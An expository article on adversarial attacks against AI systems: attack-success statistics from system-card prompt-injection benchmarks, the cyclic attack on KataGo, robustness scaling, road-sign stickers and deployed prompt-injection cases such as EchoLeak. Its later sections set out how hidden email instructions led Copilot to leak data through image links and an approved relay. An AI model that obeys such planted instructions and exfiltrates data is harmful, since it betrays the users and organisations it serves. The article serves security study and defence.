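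The theory also helps with extrapolation. If a researcher makes 1,000 attempts on each target, most targets with a p far below 0.1% will show no successes, so the researcher can't tell a p of 0.01% from a p of 0.0001%. But the researcher can still count the targets with no successes. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a distribution to all the targets, including these, and calculate b from it. On synthetic data where b was known, their error was about a tenth of the error from fitting a straight line to the averages.

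### What developers have measured

Anthropic publishes attack success rates by number of attempts in its system cards, the testing reports that accompany its models. The *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 includes results from the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, which the security firm Gray Swan built from attacks submitted to a public competition. Gray Swan selected attacks that had worked on several models and measured the probability that at least one succeeds within 1, 10 or 100 attempts. The attacks were written in advance, so they don't adapt to the model's responses.

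According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the success rate against Opus 4.5 was 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63% at a hundred. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, rates were as high as 92%. With p = 4.7%, the formula for independent attempts gives 38% at ten and 99% at a hundred. As in the example with two targets, it is close at ten attempts and much too high at a hundred. A power law through the first and last figures has b = 0.41 and gives 30% at ten attempts, which is also close. Three figures are too few to establish a power law, but they are enough to rule out the formula for independent attempts.

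These figures probably include both attacks typed by the user and instructions planted by a third party. For planted instructions alone, and after corrections to the benchmark's grading, Anthropic's later system card for Opus 4.6 reports a 16.5% attack success rate against Opus 4.5 at a hundred attempts. So either 63% or 16.5% can be reported for the same model, benchmark and number of attempts.

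Planted instructions had a success rate of 14.8% against Opus 4.6 at a hundred attempts, or 21.7% with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before acting. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports 14.4%, or 9.6% with extended thinking. Extended thinking therefore made Opus 4.6 easier to attack, which Anthropic could not explain, but made Opus 4.8 harder to attack.

Anthropic has since retired ART because its models had nearly reached the best possible score. In July 2026, its card for Claude Opus 5 reported results on a newer benchmark called Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI), which Gray Swan built with several AI developers and government institutes. IPI has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, again selected because they worked on several models. Every attack comes from a third party and aims at serious harm, such as leaking private data or making an unintended payment. The attack success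 rate against Opus 5 was 0.2% at one attempt and 2.0% at fifteen.

The table compares such figures with the formula. In the rows marked "Shade", Gray Swan's automated attacker of that name attacked each scenario up to 200 times, and the measured rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The models in these rows all used extended thinking and had no additional safeguards.

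| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Measured rate | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, ART | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, ART | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 5, IPI | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Opus 4.8, IPI | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, IPI | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, Shade | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |
| Opus 4.8, coding, Shade | 7.03% | 200 | 57.5% | over 99.9% |
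| Opus 5, coding, Shade | 0.56% | 200 | 32.5% | 67% |
| Opus 5, graphical interface, Shade | 0.54% | 200 | 7.1% | 66% |

The measured rate is lower than the formula's result in every row. The difference is small for Opus 5 on IPI because fifteen attempts at a 0.2% success rate are too few to succeed on all the easier targets. Rounding also affects this comparison, since a published 0.2% could be between 0.15% and 0.25%, for which the formula gives 2.2% to 3.7%.

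On the same IPI test, the attack success rate at fifteen attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. The fall from 4.7% for Opus 4.5 to 0.2% for Opus 5 does not measure how much the models improved, because ART and IPI use different attacks and scenarios.

Anthropic also reports attack success rates after fifteen attempts for other models on IPI: 2.6% for Claude Mythos 5, 5.9% for Claude Sonnet 5, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The three versions of GPT-5.6 had rates of 20.0% (Sol), 30.4% (Terra) and 43.9% (Luna). Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards, while the other companies' public services may have had some, so this difference doesn't obviously favour Claude.

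The ranking depends on the attacks, though. Sol was the hardest of the three versions of GPT-5.6 to attack on IPI, but the easiest when OpenAI tested them with its own planted instructions. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's tests, an average of 3.77% of attempts succeeded against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna.

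In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, the newer model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test.

### The same model in different settings

In the Shade results, the attack success rate for a single model varied widely with the task. When Opus 4.6 worked as a coding agent, none of the 200 attempts on any scenario succeeded. When it operated a computer through a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and attackers succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios within 200 attempts. Additional safeguards reduced these rates to 9.7% and 57.1%. A company that had seen only the coding result could have badly underestimated the risk of letting the same model fill in web forms. However, part of the difference comes from the attackers, because Gray Swan had recently strengthened the one for graphical interfaces.

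Success can be just as uneven within one setting. Anthropic ran Shade against Opus 5 in 14 scenarios with a graphical interface, for a total of 2,800 attempts. About 15 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same scenario. If success had been equally likely everywhere, roughly nine of the 14 scenarios would have had at least one success. The 0.54% average describes none of the scenarios well, because attempts succeeded about 7.5% of the time in one and never in the other 13. An attacker who knew this and could choose the scenario would have an even chance of succeeding within nine attempts.

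This unevenness is partly good news for a developer, since most scenarios had no successes in 200 attempts and one repair might remove all the known successes. But a scenario with no successes can still have a p above zero. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 on the same kind of task, one scenario went from no successes in 200 attempts without safeguards to one success in 200 with them. The safeguards had presumably not made the model weaker, and the scenario had a low p, with the attacker getting lucky once.

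### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

Counting successes can't show which targets are more resistant if every attempt so far has failed. With a language model, a researcher can instead calculate the probability of a particular harmful answer, because the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. This works even if a query would produce the answer only once in a million tries and nobody has ever seen it succeed.

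Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such probabilities to forecast failures in much larger numbers of queries than they test. They define the elicitation probability of a query as the probability that the model's response to it shows some unwanted behaviour. If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ and the model answers each once, the probability of at least one failure is

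1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This reduces to the earlier formula if all queries are equally dangerous. In practice a few queries often account for much of the risk, so the forecast depends on how dangerous the worst ones are. Let Q(n) be the level of danger that one query in n reaches or exceeds. A test with 1,000 queries can estimate Q(100) and, less reliably, Q(1,000), but a model in public use may receive millions of queries.

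To extrapolate, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and minima, shows that the highest values of many kinds of random quantity approach one of three standard shapes. The researchers assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution. Its tail has a convenient property: if S(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ, then for high scores

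log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

where a is negative. They estimate a and b by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. At the score that one query in n exceeds, S(ψ) is 1/n, so aψ + b = −log n. Solving for ψ and converting back to a probability gives

−log Q(n) ≈ e^(b/a) · n^(1/a)

Because a is negative, −log Q(n) again falls as a power law in n, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies it by the same factor.

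For example, suppose a test finds that the most dangerous query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of about 1 in a million, and the most dangerous in a thousand has 1 in 10,000. Using base-10 logarithms, −log Q has fallen from 6 to 4, which is two thirds of its earlier value. Another tenfold increase in the number of queries brings it to 2.67, and the next to 1.78. The forecast is therefore that one query in 100,000 has an elicitation probability of at least 1.7%, far higher than any seen in the test.

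Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual safety training wrote large numbers of queries, and the researchers measured how four models responded. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time across all settings, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000.

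A factor of ten is a wide margin, and some forecasts missed by much more. The average error over all settings was a factor of about 50. The method still did better than a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores, which had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk less often, in 34% of cases compared with 72% for the simpler method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they would falsely reassure a developer. The forecasts depend heavily on which ten queries happen to score highest, and the true maximum also depends partly on chance.

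The more serious limitation, which ordinary error rates share, is that the forecast holds only if later queries come from the same source as the test queries. An attacker who studies a refusal and rewrites the request is no longer drawing from that source, so Jones and colleagues restrict their forecasts of misuse to non-adaptive attackers.

### Attackers who learn

If every failure gives the attacker useful information, p rises with each attempt. Suppose the first attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and each failure adds 0.1 percentage points, so that the tenth attempt has a 1% chance. The probability of at least one success in 100 attempts is then 99.5%, compared with 9.5% if the attempts were independent and each had a 0.1% chance.

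Nobody knows how quickly p rises for real attackers, but Anthropic's cards show that a better attacker can succeed more often with the same number of attempts. The first version of Shade never succeeded against Opus 4.5 in a graphical interface when the model used extended thinking, even with 200 attempts per scenario. A stronger version succeeded against the same model in 28.0% of single attempts and in 78.6% of scenarios within 200 attempts. In coding, the standard version of Shade found no successful attacks on Anthropic's latest models, so Gray Swan trained a new one against Opus 4.6 and other older models. The new version succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 57.5% of the coding scenarios, although it had not trained on that model. The earlier attacks therefore failed at least as much because the attacker was weak as because the models were strong.

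Attackers outside a test also face obstacles that Shade does not. Anthropic notes that they usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. Detection can matter more than a low p. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure leads with probability q to the provider closing the attacker's account. The probability of succeeding before this happens is

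p / (p + (1 − p)q)

With p = 0.1% and q = 1%, an attacker with one account has about a 9% chance of ever succeeding, however many attempts they are willing to make. An attacker who can open ten accounts, one after another, has about a 61% chance.

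## Does a more capable system leave an attacker less to find?

AI systems make fewer mistakes as they improve, so attackers might run out of mistakes to exploit. The board game Go is a good test of this because Go programs have been stronger than any human player for years. A Go program that learns by playing against itself also faces an opponent that is trying to win in every training game. In idealised versions of this training, the program provably ends up with a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

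In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

### How KataGo plays

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 × 19 points. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group. A player who fills every empty point next to an enemy group captures the whole group and removes it from the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins, so much of the skill lies in judging which groups are safe.

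KataGo's neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. The program then searches ahead. It follows a promising line of play until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated, runs the network on that position, and uses the result to update its estimates for the moves leading there. Each pass is roughly what Go programmers call a visit. Without any search, KataGo was about as strong as one of the top 100 European players. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits per move, it was much stronger than the best humans.

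### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues allowed their attacking program only legal moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the network's weights, which puts the attack somewhere between white-box and black-box.

The attacking program started with a random network and learned from games against a frozen copy of KataGo. It trained only on its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. A program that loses every game has little to learn from, so the researchers started it against early, weaker versions of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, they switched to a stronger version or let KataGo search more.

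The first successful attack exploited the end of the game, which comes when both players pass. Without search, KataGo passed while a few enemy stones remained inside its territory. Under the scoring rules it had trained on, that territory earned it no points. This attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result, and the attack lost all 1,000 test games.

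They repeated the training against the repaired version, and the new attacking program learned a different plan, which is described on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. The program first builds a group that KataGo surrounds, then surrounds the ring of KataGo's stones around that group. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically puts its chance of winning above 99%, and this estimate often collapses only one move before the capture that decides the game.

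This cyclic attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move. It won 82% of 50 games at one million visits and 72% of 50 games at ten million, which take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. With 50 games, the last figure could be off by about 13 percentage points either way. More search clearly helps KataGo, but it still lost most games after a roughly 2,400-fold increase. This is probably because every additional visit relies on the same network, which evaluates rings incorrectly wherever they appear, so search helps mainly when it reaches the capture itself.

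The attacking program beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it is a poor Go player that even human novices beat. Giving it more than 600 search visits per move didn't help, which fits the view that it wins by exploiting one specific weakness in KataGo and not by reading the game more deeply.

People can use the same weakness. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the researchers, studied the attacking program's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. On a public Go server, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that the team did not run. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero, another superhuman program, when each used 100,000 visits per move. Other people have since used cyclic attacks against several more Go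 programs.

The attacking program itself transferred less well, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against a third program, ELF OpenGo. It still predicted its opponent's replies as if it were playing KataGo, and wrong predictions probably matter less to a person who understands the plan.

### What a rating measures

A Go program's rating reflects its results against its usual opponents, so it measures average rather than worst-case performance. KataGo played extremely well on average but extremely badly in the worst case.

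Opponents in Go choose half the moves, so they strongly influence which positions come up. Someone playing a competent human has little reason to attempt the cyclic plan, because the human would notice the danger and save the ring. KataGo apparently did not attempt it against itself often enough to learn the correct response. Its rating was accurate for the positions that ordinary opponents reach, but the attacking program steered the game towards other positions.

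In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone head start, which Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* puts at roughly 18 points. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), many experts had thought that even one win would be a success, and Shin would not claim that he could win consistently with two stones. He had studied KataGo for months, but the newspapers describe conventional play. He cut a large group in two in the second game and concentrated on territory in the third. Shin needed a two-stone head start, whereas Pelrine could use the attack to win even after giving KataGo nine stones. They faced different versions of KataGo under different conditions, so the gap only roughly indicates how much the attack helps.

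### Attempts to repair KataGo

A human can explain the cyclic attack to a novice in a few minutes, so a superhuman program should be able to learn the defence. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways of teaching programs the defence.

The simplest defense was to train KataGo on the attack. In December 2022, its developer, David Wu, began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way, and he later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. If KataGo misjudged rings because its training games had rarely included them, this should have fixed the problem. The original attacking program won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023 that used only 32 visits per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against defended networks, it won 47% of games at 4,096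 visits.

Tseng and colleagues then attacked the December 2023 network, which had received more than twice as much of this practice. A retrained attacking program won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists a 27% win rate for the same attack at 65,536 visits. Another program exploited an unrelated weakness. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from capturing one in return. This "gift attack" won 91% of games at 512 visits but did less well against deeper search. Wu added positions from both attacks to the training. A third program, which used a larger, more elongated ring, still won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

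Wu's practice positions came from known attacks, so Tseng and colleagues tried an arms race, hoping to exhaust new ones. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest attacking program until its results stopped improving, then trained the attacking program against the improved KataGo. KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against each attack it practised on. Even so, the attacking program from the last round won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A separate program that had not taken part in the earlier rounds won 81% at 512 visits, after training with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended KataGo. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the arms race did give KataGo some protection. The attacking programs in all nine rounds used rings. To a person the rings looked much alike and were equally easy to defend against, but learning to handle one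 kind did not reliably help KataGo against the next.

The third defence changed the network's design. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Wu had suggested that such a network may learn a local rule for deciding whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large groups. A transformer can relate distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a design first used for images. The program reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits per move. A retrained attacking program beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The original attacking program, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

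| Program under attack | Attacking program | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | original cyclic | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022 | original cyclic | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | retrained | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | retrained | 65,536 | 27% |
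| KataGo, May 2024 | retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | newly trained | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

The researchers spent different amounts of computing power on the attacks, so the rows don't cleanly rank the defences. For example, the May 2024 network may have faced a better attack than the December 2023 network, so it wasn't necessarily weaker.

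*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports more success with a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, its estimated chance of falling for the attack was 23.9%, compared with 70.4% for a purely convolutional network. But the test used old games, not an attacking program trained against the new network, and KataGo's original attacker also seemed harmless until somebody retrained it.

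KataGo has since moved to transformers. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports in its announcement *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that the new networks play more strongly and misread complicated fights less often. Nobody appears to have published a test of these networks against cyclic attacks.

With convolution ruled out as the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. Training a program only against copies of itself does little to make it explore plans that the copies would never try. They also found that defending against a known attack takes relatively little computing power. In the arms race, training the attacking programs took 18 times as much computing power as training the defence, so faster ways of finding attacks would let a defender practise against many more of them. Wang and colleagues think it plausible that far more training of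 this kind could make exploiting KataGo require too much computing power to be practical.

"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" acknowledges that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Training the cyclic attack also took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and few attackers could match that share for a frontier language model. However, the attack had to be trained only once, and a person could then learn it from game records.

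### Larger language models

With language models, researchers can compare many sizes of the same design. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and several models from the newer Qwen2.5 family. They first trained the models for simple classification tasks such as recognising spam. The main attack then used the model's gradient to choose ten tokens (words or word fragments) to add to the end of a text. The researchers counted only texts that a model had classified correctly before the attack, so a weak model's ordinary mistakes did not count as successes for the attacker.

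For models not trained against attacks, size was an unreliable defence. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On comparing the lengths of two words, size made no apparent difference.

Howe and colleagues then trained the models adversarially. On several tasks, five rounds of training reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. The larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, although each example took more computing power. They were also more robust to a moderate change in the attack. When the added tokens appeared shortly before the end of the text, the large models kept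 most of their robustness, while the small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens came at the beginning, the training did not reliably protect models of any size.

To compare the two sides' costs, let D be the computing power that the defender spends on this training and A the computing power that the attacker needs for a 2% success rate. The results for spam roughly follow

A ∝ D^s

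with s below 1 for every model size. If s were 0.5, for example, a defender who spent four times as much would only force the attacker to spend twice as much. The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew, though, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually come out ahead if this continues. The largest model they trained in this way had about 12 billion parameters, so extending the trend to today's frontier models is speculative.

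### More time to reason

Reasoning models work through a problem in text before they answer, and a developer can let them do this for longer without retraining them. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether longer reasoning makes two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, more resistant to attacks. They did not train the models against these attacks.

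In one set of tests, a model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked passage in which the attacker tried to make it answer 42, the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer. In another, the model answered a question from a web page containing planted instructions to output a particular word. In most of these settings, the attack success rate approached zero as the models reasoned for longer, though it sometimes rose at first. With very little reasoning, the model couldn't work out seven times the right answer, so the attack failed. A somewhat more capable system can therefore be easier to attack, because it is better at doing what the attacker wants.

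Longer reasoning did not help when the rule was unclear. If an attacker removed the obviously harmful purpose from a forbidden request and asked for general information instead, the model often complied however long it reasoned, and it was debatable whether the answer broke any rule. Zaremba and colleagues list four things a safe response requires. The developer must have a rule that covers the case, and the model must know the rule, tell instructions from other material, and apply the rule to an unfamiliar input. They claim that longer reasoning helps only with applying the rule.

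Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per successful attack at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the three levels in between. If the attempts were independent, these averages would mean success rates of about 9% and 4% per attempt. This conversion is rough because people learn from failed attempts. Still, the success rate only roughly halved, a much smaller drop than in the arithmetic tests, where it fell to near zero.

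Attackers can also target a model's reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that makes a model reason less, and it weakened o1-mini considerably more than o1-preview. Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, confirmed that smaller open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 can also benefit from longer reasoning, but only if the attacker cannot see the reasoning, a condition that earlier work had assumed without stating. When the attacker could see it, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. One plausible explanation is that a model may write out forbidden material while considering whether to refuse, and has more chances to do so the longer it reasons. Hiding the reasoning does not fully solve the problem, because some attacks extract hidden reasoning and some models use tools while they reason.

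*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) helps explain why the benefit of extra reasoning varies so much between models. It hypothesizes that extra reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. Training against attacks makes such inputs more familiar, so models that are already robust should gain the most from reasoning for longer. Consistent with this, less robust models also benefited when the researchers weakened the attack, which kept the inputs closer to ordinary ones.

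### Capable models that resist attack

Some recent models are more capable than their predecessors and much harder to attack. On the IPI benchmark of planted instructions, for example, attacks succeeded less than half as often against Claude Opus 5 as against Claude Opus 4.8. Greater capability seems to be part of the reason, because a model that can't identify who wrote a sentence on a web page, or predict what would follow from obeying it, is unlikely to recognise a planted instruction.

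But capability alone would not explain why GPT-5.6 Sol, another leading model tested at about the same time, did much worse than both. Developers also train their models to resist attacks, so a finished model's result reflects both this training and the model's general ability. Howe and colleagues could separate the two because they tested the same models before and after such training. They found that the training reliably improved resistance, whereas size mainly affected how many training examples a model needed and how well it handled changes in the attack.

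## Are deployed systems attacked this way in practice?

Researchers carried out almost all of the attacks described so far, often on systems they had set up themselves. The main exception is spam, whose senders have disguised messages for more than twenty years to get past filters. It is harder to establish whether criminals also attack road-sign readers, email assistants and web-browsing agents, because reports often mix strong and weak evidence.

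A laboratory demonstration, in which researchers attack a system they set up for the experiment, shows that a weakness can exist. A product demonstration, in which they attack something customers use, shows that a manufacturer has shipped the weakness. Researchers normally tell the manufacturer before publishing one. Only a hostile attack, by someone who wants to steal, cheat or do damage, shows that somebody considers the weakness worth exploiting, and the attack may still fail.

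Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, published by the security company Forcepoint in August 2026, opens by calling prompt injection a threat that has reached the field. Gibney labels the experiment itself a laboratory demonstration. He hid an instruction in an email and gave it to a summariser that had no safeguards and no customers. The hijacking worked, but a test on such a system can't show what happens in the field.

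### Stickers on road signs

In 2018 Eykholt and colleagues showed that printed stickers on a stop sign could hide it from an object detector, a program that finds and labels the objects in a picture. The sign and stickers were real, but the detectors were academic models, not the software in any car. Work of this kind drew wide press coverage, much of it about ways to confuse self-driving cars.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial recognition system, using altered speed-limit signs that consistently fooled a car under real driving conditions. Two later studies also tested attacks on commercial cars, but each used only one car model.

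Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, tested four recent car models from leading brands in the United States. They used the three published attacks that had hidden real signs from recognition models other than the one they were designed on: the 2018 stickers, a 2019 attack by Zhao and colleagues and a 2022 attack by Jia and colleagues. The code for these attacks was not public, so they rebuilt all three. On the academic models, the rebuilt attacks worked about as well as the originals or better, so poor copies are unlikely to explain the results on the cars.

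The researchers drove the cars past signs on the roof of an empty car park, in bright afternoon sun, at 5 miles per hour. They couldn't inspect the cars' software, so they designed each sticker using one of two public models and relied on the attack transferring to the cars. Two cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, including one that recognised both. This gave 30 combinations of attack, design model, car and sign, and the researchers tried each one three times.

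The car recognised the sign every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and missed it every time in the other two. Both successful attacks involved stop signs and the same car, one with the 2018 stickers and one with the 2019 attack. The overall success rate was 6.7%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between academic models. The 2022 attack had the best published record, including a success against an unnamed commercial car, but it failed against all four cars tested.

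The two successes still matter. The 2018 stickers transferred less than 20% of the time in the original work, but they worked on all three runs against a car that people can buy. The same attack failed against that car when the researchers used the other public model to design it, so an attacker without a car to test on could not have known which version to print.

### Why most of the stickers failed

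Wang and colleagues think one reason is how cars store the signs they recognise. They showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past where it had been. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. These cars store a recognised sign until they have passed its location.

To hide a sign from this kind of system, an attack must therefore work throughout the car's approach. Suppose the approach contains m moments at which the car could recognise and store the sign, and the attack works with probability x at each moment, independently of the others. Then

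probability of hiding a real sign = x^m

probability of making a fake sign appear = 1 − (1 − x)^m

The second formula applies to repeated attempts by an attacker, because a fake sign only has to fool the car once. With x = 50% and m = 5, the attacker hides a real sign 3% of the time and makes a fake one appear 97% of the time. Earlier papers usually averaged over all the camera frames, which would give 50% in both cases.

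The researchers estimated what this does to attacks on academic models when the attacker knows the model completely:

| Attack hiding a stop sign | Average success per frame | Estimated success over the whole approach |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 stickers | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| 2019 attack | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| 2022 attack | 47.5% | 5.2% |

Storing stop signs cannot fully explain the results, though. The one car that did not store them resisted all six attacks on it, and both successful attacks were on the same car, which did store them. Each combination of sticker and car also either failed all three times or succeeded all three times. Independent chance at each moment would probably have produced some mixed results, so it seems more likely that a given sticker either works on a car's software or doesn't.

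The low speed probably also helped the cars recognise the signs. At 5 miles per hour, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, roughly the distance at which the tests began, but at 30 miles per hour it takes less than four. A faster car has fewer chances to recognise a sign, so stickers that failed on the car park roof might work better on a road.

The researchers also tested only attacks that hide signs. Storage should make fake-sign attacks easier, and they estimate that the fake-sign version of the 2019 attack would succeed 64% of the time against academic models it was not designed on, compared with 12% for the hiding version. They estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four.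 They judged each attack by whether the car displayed the sign to the driver, who could still see the real one through the windscreen.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found they could steal information from it by sending an employee a single email. They named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

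*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the chain of events. The email contains instructions for Copilot, worded as an ordinary business request to the employee. Microsoft's classifier for detecting planted instructions let the email through. The instructions have no effect until the employee asks Copilot a question, perhaps about a project. Copilot then searches the mailbox and files for relevant material and passes the attacker's email to its language model along with internal documents. The model follows the planted instructions, selecting sensitive details and writing them into the web address of an image that it includes in its answer.

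Two more safeguards should have kept the data inside the company. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but the filter missed links in an alternative format. The program displaying the answer loaded images automatically, but only from addresses Microsoft had approved. One approved address belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetches web content on request, so the attacker could use it as a relay. The image request then reached the attacker's server with the stolen details in the address. The employee didn't need to click on anything and would have seen, at most, what looked like a broken image.

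The model's mistake would have leaked nothing by this route if the filter had recognised the other link format, or if the Teams service had not been on the approved list. The damage an adversarial input can do therefore depends on the software around the model as well as on how often the model follows the instructions in that input.

Microsoft repaired the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Security published the details on 11 June. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5. These scores describe what an attacker could have done, and Microsoft reported no evidence that anybody had used the flaw against its customers. Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known case of an attacker weaponising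 prompt injection to extract data from an AI product, but the researchers who reported the flaw extracted the data themselves, as a serious demonstration on a deployed product.

Researchers have found similar flaws both before and after EchoLeak. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an email attack on the same Microsoft assistant, which a researcher reported in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. Like EchoLeak, it moved data from the inbox into a web address, but it required the user to click the link, and EchoLeak did not. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also covers ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when users had connected it to their Gmail accounts. The agent visited the attacker's address from OpenAI's servers, so the request might never appear in the records of the user's browser or employer. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August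 2025, and there is no sign of a campaign against real users.

An attacker can deliver instructions through a bank transfer as well as an email. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, put theirs in the description of a €0.02 transfer. When the recipient asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, it read the description and could be made to produce convincing phishing messages. Their account comes from Blue41, the company that sold Bunq the help, but the mechanism is familiar. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that the security firm Salt Labs got the agent Manus to run code hidden in an email. Manus warned its owner only after the code had run. Its developer has since fixed the flaw.

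### False facts instead of orders

In all these cases, the attacker's text contains instructions for the model. Developers have trained newer models to ignore such instructions, with considerable success. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that supplies false facts instead of instructions. The agent then makes the wrong decision while doing exactly what its user asked.

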